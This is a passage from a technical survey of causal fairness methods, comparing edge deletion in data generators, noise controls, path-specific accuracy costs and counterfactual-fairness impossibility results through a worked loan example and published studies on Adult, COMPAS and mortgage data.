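In a test of these equivalences on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute, the counterfactually fair predictor almost exactly met the matching standard in each case, though it often missed the other two by a wide margin. The equivalences assume that effects do not cancel out by coincidence and that, once the protected attribute is known, the features it affects contain no further information about the outcome.

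The loan example violates the last assumption because race affects postcode and income, and both help to predict approval. Anthis and Veitch build their fair predictor by averaging an ordinary model's predictions for C=0 and C=1. Here the average is 0.15 + 0.3Z + 0.4I, the same function a model learns after an analyst deletes C→Y. This predictor is not counterfactually fair.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) gives a more precise relation for a version of counterfactual fairness that holds only part of a person's noise fixed. This version infers a hidden value V for each person, changes the protected attribute, and draws new features from those of people with the same V in the other group. The rest of the noise, such as a neighbour who distracts a student from homework, counts as chance. Under the paper's assumptions, this version is equivalent to demographic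 parity among people with the same V. The lender who approves high earners from C=0 and low earners from C=1 would fail this test if V were each person's income rank within their group.

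## What edge deletion costs in accuracy and data distortion

Deleting an edge removes information that helps predict the recorded outcomes, so a model trained on the repaired file usually predicts them less well. The next table shows how much worse the predictions get in the loan example, measured against the lender's original decisions. Squared error is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Accuracy is the share of correct answers when the model approves everyone with a predicted chance of approval above 50%.

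| Edges deleted | Squared error | Accuracy | Gap in average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1675 | 72.5% | 0.33 |
| C→Y | 0.1700 | 72.5% | 0.23 |
| C→Y, Z→Y | 0.1998 | 72.5% | 0.08 |
| C→Y, Z→Y, I→Y | 0.2498 | 51.5% | 0 |

No model could get an error below 0.1675 with these columns, because the lender's decisions are partly random. Deleting C→Y adds only 0.0025 to the error and removes 0.10 of the gap. Deleting Z→Y as well adds 0.0298 and removes another 0.15. Deleting I→Y removes the last 0.08 but adds 0.0500 to the error, because income has the largest weight in the lender's rule.

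Accuracy does not fall until the analyst deletes I→Y. The two models trained after the milder repairs both approve every high earner and reject every low earner. The model trained with no edges deleted disagrees with them only about applicants whose chance was exactly 50%, for whom either decision is right half the time. A report that gave only accuracy would make deleting Z→Y appear to have no downside.

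### How far the repaired file departs from the original

A repair also changes the records, and the number of changes depends partly on whether the program redraws decisions with fresh random noise. If it deletes no edges and only redraws every approval this way from the lender's own rule, it still flips 33.5% of the decisions. An applicant with a 50% chance of approval, for example, has a 50% chance of getting a different result the second time. Deleting C→Y raises the share of flipped decisions only to 35.2%, and deleting Z→Y as well raises it to 41.0%, so most of the changes come from the redraw and have nothing to do with discrimination.

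The program can avoid the needless changes by inferring each applicant's noise from the decision and keeping it. For example, an approved applicant who had a 90% chance of approval must have had noise below 0.9. If deleting C→Y lowers that chance to 85%, the program keeps the approval with probability 0.85/0.90, or about 94%. Rejected applicants with the same chances stay rejected. This method changes no decisions when no edge is deleted, 5% when C→Y is deleted, and 17.4% when both C→Y and Z→Y are deleted.

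Researchers use several measures of data distortion, which give very different impressions of the same repair. The figures below ignore chance variation between samples, and chi-squared is calculated for a file of 10,000 applicants.

| Measure | Nothing deleted, fresh noise | C→Y deleted, noise kept | C→Y and Z→Y deleted, noise kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| decisions changed | 33.5% | 5.0% | 17.4% |
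| Gower distance | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| total variation, all four columns | 0 | 0.050 | 0.174 |
| total variation, average over pairs of columns | 0 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| chi-squared | 0 | 186 | 2,589 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 | 0.008 | 0.084 |

The D-BIAS tool measures distortion with Gower distance, which compares the original and altered data row by row. Changing one decision in a four-column file gives that row a distance of 0.25, so adding irrelevant columns would lower the measured distortion for the same change. The measure also requires each row to have a matching original, so it can't be applied to synthetic records that don't correspond to real people.

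Total variation is the smallest share of records that must change to turn one distribution into the other. It cannot detect a program that reshuffles decisions among similar people, as the column for fresh noise shows. It is therefore a reasonable measure for a synthetic file but a poor one for a bank that wants to keep its customers' real records. Averaging over pairs of columns makes the calculation easier in wide files, but it can miss patterns that involve three columns, such as a postcode bonus that only one group receives.

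Chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of records, so the same repair of 100,000 applicants would score ten times as high. It also gives extra weight to changes in rare combinations of values. Kullback–Leibler divergence does not depend on the size of the file, but it becomes infinite if the repair eliminates any combination that the original file contained. Its value also changes if the analyst swaps the two files.

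None of these measures distinguishes changes that remove discrimination from accidental damage to the data. The original data has zero distortion even though all its discrimination is intact, and any successful repair must score worse. Distortion is therefore useful mainly for comparing repairs that remove the same paths to the same extent.

### Ten generators and 2,640 runs

Golob and colleagues measured both kinds of cost on the Adult and COMPAS data. They put DECAF's three sets of cuts into ten generators from four families and completed 2,640 runs:

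- Three marginals-based generators count how often values in pairs of columns occur together, add noise to the counts for privacy, and sample records that fit them. Their graphs have edges but no arrows, so a cut forbids the program from using certain pairs.
- Four causal GANs comprise DECAF and three variants, two of them private.
- Two causal diffusion models, one of them private, use a separate denoising network for each column.
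- The last generator uses TabPFN, the pre-trained network mentioned earlier, to predict each column from its causes, with the real records as examples.

The researchers compared each run that had a cut with an otherwise identical run without one, using the same random seed. They trained a classifier on each synthetic file and tested it on data from real people. The table shows demographic-parity gaps, and for runs with several protected attributes, it shows the largest gap. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The table leaves out runs in which the classifier predicted poorly even without a cut.

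| Family | Cut | Adult, gap | Adult, AUC | COMPAS, gap | COMPAS, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginals-based | none | 0.210 | 0.794 | 0.234 | 0.662 |
| | conditional fairness | 0.125 | 0.737 | 0.178 | 0.644 |
| | demographic parity | 0.103 | 0.640 | 0.168 | 0.626 |
| causal GAN | none | 0.164 | 0.770 | 0.254 | 0.653 |
| | conditional fairness | 0.036 | 0.612 | 0.219 | 0.620 |
| | demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.554 |
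| causal diffusion | none | 0.159 | 0.805 | 0.218 | 0.647 |
| | conditional fairness | 0.039 | 0.622 | 0.159 | 0.601 |
| | demographic parity | 0.025 | 0.493 | 0.137 | 0.515 |
| TabPFN | none | 0.200 | 0.846 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| | conditional fairness | 0.081 | 0.655 | 0.225 | 0.633 |
| | demographic parity | 0.056 | 0.489 | 0.104 | 0.536 |

The cuts reduced the average gap in every family, which is good evidence that edge deletion does not depend on DECAF's particular design. On Adult, the cut for conditional fairness removed between 41% (marginals-based) and 78% (causal GANs) of the gap. It was less effective on COMPAS, where the reduction for causal GANs, 0.035, was smaller than its margin of error.

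Golob and colleagues report an average AUC loss of about 0.08 for conditional fairness and 0.16 for demographic parity. Losses were larger on the Adult dataset, where the three families with arrows in their graphs lost 0.16 to 0.19 under conditional fairness and 0.24 to 0.36 under demographic parity. TabPFN started with an AUC of 0.846, close to the 0.863 of a classifier trained on real records, and fell below 0.5 after edges were deleted.

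Deleting edges barely changed how closely the generated data resembled the real data. The total variation distance between the two, averaged over pairs of columns, rose by 0.001 under conditional fairness and 0.003 under demographic parity. The choice of generator mattered far more. On the Adult dataset, the distance was 0.047 for the marginals-based generator MST, 0.057 for TabPFN and 0.597 for DECAF.

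The tiny change in average fidelity can hide larger changes involving the outcome, because most pairs of columns do not include it. In a file with 15 columns, only 14 of the 105 pairs do. If a cut changed the fidelity of each of those 14 pairs by 0.05 and left the rest alone, the average would change by less than 0.007. AUC fell sharply in the same runs because it depends directly on how the outcome relates to the other columns.

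Deleting an edge lowered AUC about 2.5 times as much in a graph with arrows as in a marginals-based graph, although both reduced the gap by about 0.03 per edge. Golob and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because a marginals-based generator never learns the forbidden relationship, while the others learn it first and then receive the unfamiliar combinations of causes described earlier. But as with a dropped race column, other columns can absorb part of an effect that the generator never learns. This may help explain why the marginals-based files kept more of their gap on Adult.

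Stronger privacy did not make the cuts less effective. After the cut for conditional fairness, the average gap for the six private generators stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 at all three privacy levels. One private GAN failed in 47% of its runs by giving every synthetic person the same outcome.

### How much of the smaller gap comes from lost accuracy

A classifier that guesses at random treats all groups alike, so deleting an edge can shrink the gap between groups just by making the data less informative. Golob and colleagues tested for this in a separate study of 11 datasets. They scrambled the labels in the synthetic data until the classifier had lost as much AUC as it would have lost from the deletion, then measured how much the gap had shrunk.

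With TabPFN, this noise reduced the gap 98% as much as cutting edges for demographic parity did, and 82% as much as cutting them for conditional fairness. With causal diffusion, the figures were 96% and 75%. A publisher who cares only about the overall gap could have gotten most of that reduction by adding random errors.

The loan example gives a similar result. Suppose a program replaces a random 63% of the approval decisions with draws at the overall approval rate of 51.5%. A model trained on the new file has a squared error of 0.1998, the same as after deleting C→Y and Z→Y. The noise reduces the overall gap from 0.33 to 0.12, which is 83% of the reduction from the deletions.

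| Change to the loan file | Squared error | Overall gap | Gap at equal income | Weight on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1675 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 63% of decisions scrambled | 0.1998 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C→Y and Z→Y deleted | 0.1998 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.40 |

Noise weakens every influence on the decision, legitimate or not, whereas the deletions remove the influence of race and postcode and leave that of income alone. The noise control therefore undermines the case for the demographic parity cut, which aims only to close the overall gap, much more than the case for the conditional fairness cut. A fair test of the conditional fairness cut would compare people with the same admissible values, which the control did not do.

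Golob and colleagues also compared deleting edges with eight standard methods that act later, on the finished synthetic data, the classifier or its predictions. They used a benchmark by Angelozzi and Arcolezi and data from MST. The table shows the remaining gap for some of these methods at the middle of three privacy settings.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| no mitigation | 0.073 | 0.190 |
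| cut for conditional fairness | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| cut for demographic parity | 0.006 | 0.148 |
| fairness constraint during training | 0.058 | 0.053 |
| adjusting predictions to equalise error rates | 0.015 | 0.023 |

Deleting edges for demographic parity did best on Adult, but adjusting the predictions did far better on COMPAS. With the strictest privacy setting, deleting edges for conditional fairness did not help on COMPAS (0.111, compared with 0.109 without mitigation). The comparison is weak evidence for any method, because every classifier was at most about a point more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, and some were less accurate.

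The practical argument for deleting edges in the generator is that it corrects the dataset itself, so people who download a public dataset can skip a later correction. One such correction, adjusting predictions to equalise error rates, requires knowing each person's group when making the decision.

### Which labels to test against

All these costs assume that a good model should reproduce the recorded outcomes. If the outcomes are discriminatory, a model that predicts them less well may be making better decisions. Suppose the lender's bonus for C=1 was pure prejudice, and that fair decisions would follow the rule 0.15 + 0.3Z + 0.4I. Testing the same two models against each set of decisions reverses their order:

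| Model trained on | Error on the lender's decisions | Error on fair decisions |
|---|---|---|
| the original file | 0.1675 | 0.1840 |
| the file without C→Y | 0.1700 | 0.1815 |

The reversal is automatic, because each model is the best possible predictor of the data it was trained on. The reversal shows that the loss of accuracy on the old decisions is not a real loss if deleting C→Y was right, but it cannot show that the deletion was right.

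Van Breugel and colleagues could test this on their credit data because they had added the discrimination themselves and still had the original approvals. They trained a neural network on several synthetic versions of the discriminatory data, then measured how well it predicted the original approvals.

| Training data | AUC on original approvals | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, nothing severed | 0.713 | 0.511 |
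| DECAF, direct edge severed | 0.877 | 0.099 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.875 | 0.011 |
| FairGAN | 0.680 | 0.510 |
| best rival generator, ethnicity column dropped | 0.827 | 0.413 |

Severing the direct edge raised the AUC by 0.164. Dropping the ethnicity column also helped, but left most of the gap. These are the most favourable results for edge deletion, but they come from only 379 records and were obtained under favourable conditions. The researchers knew which edge carried the added discrimination and severed exactly that one. They also treated the original approvals as fair, although those were real decisions that could have been biased.

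Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, extend the argument to the fictitious world of Bothmann's earlier method, where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. They ran 25 simulations of credit applicants in a biased world and a fair one. In each simulation, they trained 11 models on the biased data with increasingly strict limits on the gap between groups. As the limits tightened, the models' AUC fell on test data from the biased world but rose on data from the fair world. It also rose on biased test data that they had repaired with FairAdapt or Bothmann's rank-preserving method.

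The fair world also removes a conflict between definitions of fairness by making the groups' rates of positive outcomes equal. When those rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot give both groups equal false-positive rates, equal false-negative rates and equally reliable positive predictions. In the biased simulations, the groups differed by up to 22 percentage points on these measures and demographic parity, compared with at most 3.6 points after either repair.

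Leininger and colleagues repaired data on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. A model trained and tested on the original data had a 19-point gap in its predictions. Models trained and tested on repaired data had gaps of about 1 point and almost the same AUC (0.712 and 0.713, compared with 0.716).

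The simulation supports the argument better than the mortgage data do, because only the simulation had a fair world to test against. In the mortgage experiment, the test labels came from the repair. Leininger and colleagues take a rising AUC on repaired test data as a sign that the repair worked, but any method that made the labels independent of race would probably pass this test, even with the wrong causal graph. They acknowledge that the graph must be correct and that they treated every effect of race as unjust. Someone who considers it fair for race to have an effect through a borrower's debts would not accept the repaired labels as the truth.

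The argument is strongest when the outcome is a past decision, such as a loan approval, because the decision may itself have been discriminatory. It is weaker when the outcome is an event, such as repayment. A default costs the lender money even if earlier discrimination made the borrower poor, so predicting defaults less accurately has a real cost.

### The cost of each path

An analyst who accepts the recorded outcomes as the standard for accuracy can ask which unfair paths can be removed with the least loss of accuracy. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) define the excess loss of a path as the increase in a model's prediction error when the model must also remove that path's effect. They compare the excess loss with the reduction in the gap between groups.

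How much removing a path increases squared error depends on which paths have already been removed. In the loan example, deleting C→Y increases it by 0.0025 if that edge is deleted first, but by 0.0100 if Z→Y is already gone. Without either edge, the model underestimates the approval chances of C=1 applicants in favoured postcodes for two reasons. The two underestimates add up, and squared error penalises one large error more than two small ones. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average each path's effect on the error over every possible order of removal. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players.

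| Path removed | Reduction in the gap | Cost if removed first | Cost if removed last | Average cost | Gap reduction per 0.01 of average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→Y | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.0140 | 0.0083 | 0.121 |
| C→Z→Y | 0.15 | 0.0223 | 0.0358 | 0.0290 | 0.052 |
| C→I→Y | 0.08 | 0.0400 | 0.0500 | 0.0450 | 0.018 |

The table assumes that the analyst cuts each path at the outcome. The last column is Plečko and Bareinboim's causal fairness/utility ratio. The direct path has the best ratio here, partly because it is weak. In a linear model, doubling an effect doubles its contribution to the gap but quadruples the utility lost by removing that effect alone.

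They applied the method to three real datasets:

- On US census data from 2018, removing the indirect effect of sex on predicted salary cost the most. Removing the direct effect gave the largest reduction in the gap for its cost.
- On COMPAS, removing the indirect effect of race cost about 12% of AUC and reduced the gap by 5%. Removing the spurious effect cost 6% and reduced it by 3%. The direct effect played almost no part.
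- On data about credit-card defaults, removing the indirect effect of sex cost about 5% of AUC and reduced the gap by 1.5%. The other two effects were close to zero, so removing them made little difference.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal point of view. They suggest that researchers who find no tension often use standards such as equal error rates, which a perfect predictor would satisfy. Their conclusion does not contradict Leininger and colleagues, because the two papers test against different labels. A constraint can never make the best possible predictor more accurate on the recorded outcomes, so only the size of the loss is uncertain.

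The ratio helps an analyst choose among paths they already consider unfair, but it cannot show which paths are unfair. A path may be discriminatory or legitimate regardless of how much deleting it would reduce accuracy or distort the data. In the credit-card example, the imagined bank keeps the indirect effect because it considers customers' spending behaviour a justifiable basis for prediction.

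### The lowest possible cost of counterfactual fairness

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove how much accuracy any method must give up to make a predictor perfectly counterfactually fair. They assume that the noise behind each person's features is independent of the protected attribute and can be calculated exactly from the features and the attribute.

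The best fair predictor then combines two predictions from an ordinary model f, one for the real person and one for the same person as a member of the other group:

fair prediction = P(C=c) × f(x, c) + P(C=c′) × f(x′, c′)

The person's real features are x, and x′ are the features they would have had in the other group. The weights are the two groups' shares of the population. For squared error, the unavoidable loss is

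excess error = Var(C) × E[(m₁(U) − m₀(U))²]

where m₁(U) and m₀(U) are the expected outcomes for a person with noise U as a member of C=1 and C=0. For yes-or-no outcomes with the usual logarithmic loss, the excess is the amount of information that race still gives about the outcome once U is known.

The earlier example in which income in thousands of dollars is 30 + 10C + U satisfies the assumptions. Suppose the lender gives each applicant a score that averages 0.01 × income + 0.1C. An applicant in C=0 who earns 34 has an expected score of 0.34. In C=1, the same person would earn 44 and have an expected score of 0.54, so the best fair prediction is 0.44. Changing race changes everyone's expected score by 0.2, so the unavoidable loss is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

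In the main loan example, a fair predictor that knew everyone's postcode and income noise would have an excess error of 0.039, if each person's noise stayed the same in both groups. Giving everyone the same prediction results in an excess error of 0.082. More than half of the 0.082 therefore comes from recording postcode and income at only two levels, which loses most of the differences between people.

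Zhou and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions change smoothly with the counterfactual features, errors in those features leave only a limited effect of race on predictions. That effect is at most the largest error multiplied by the most the prediction can change per unit of change in the features. For example, if the prediction changes by at most 0.01 per $1,000 of income, and the estimated incomes are wrong by at most $5,000, the remaining effect is at most 0.05.

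This method does not change the training data, but the user needs each applicant's race to make a prediction. The formula also measures loss against the recorded outcomes, so anyone who rejects those outcomes as biased will not accept the result as a real loss.

### When every decision-maker would prefer another rule

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* raises an objection that does not depend on past decisions. In its example, a college has a limited number of places, and its decision-makers want more graduates and a more diverse class. They agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each racial group, and disagree only about how much weight to give diversity.

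In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which in turn affected academic preparation and test scores. For each causal fairness criterion tested, a different admissions policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and more diversity than the policy that met the criterion. The paper proves that the same is true for most of these criteria, including counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions, in "almost every" possible population, and that the exceptions require exact coincidences in the data.

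The loss can be extreme. When the college could see only race and test scores, both counterfactual fairness and a path-specific version of it required a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance. The proof for counterfactual fairness also works in the loan example:

1. Take the kind of applicant with the highest chance of approval, and call that chance M. A kind is one combination of race, postcode and income.
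2. Counterfactual fairness requires M to equal the average chance of all the kinds of applicant this person could have been in the other group.
3. Nobody's chance is above M, so the average can equal M only if all those kinds have a chance of exactly M.
4. Repeating the argument from those kinds eventually reaches everyone, so every applicant has the same chance.

A lottery admits some weak applicants and rejects stronger ones from the same racial group. Admitting the stronger applicants instead would produce more graduates without changing the diversity of the class. The college could then give up part of that gain to admit a more diverse class.

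Decisions can still depend on anything that the unfair paths do not affect. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select people by age alone, which would satisfy the criterion but make little sense. The same rule gives a more reasonable result in the loan example when the unfair paths are C→Y and C→Z→Y. The lender may then use only income, which is what deleting C→Y and Z→Y achieves.

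The result depends on how much the records reveal about each person. If belonging to one group raised every test score by the same fixed amount, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting different cut-offs for the two groups. Zhou and colleagues assume a broader version of this exception, in which each person has exactly one counterpart in the other group. The admissions paper argues that such exact relationships are rare in practice. Some path-specific criteria compare averages over broader sets of people, which avoids the lottery but usually still leads to fewer graduates and less diversity.

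Another reply is that the theorem leaves out decision-makers who think it wrong in itself to treat applicants differently because of race, and who might prefer a policy with fewer graduates. The policies that do better generally use a separate cut-off for each racial group. They may be illegal in the US, where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023.

The biased-label argument is weaker here, because the college cares about who will graduate, not whom past committees admitted. The equivalent outcome for a lender is repayment, but repayment records exist only for approved loans. Approval records alone are not enough to determine whether deleting an edge would leave borrowers or the lender worse off.
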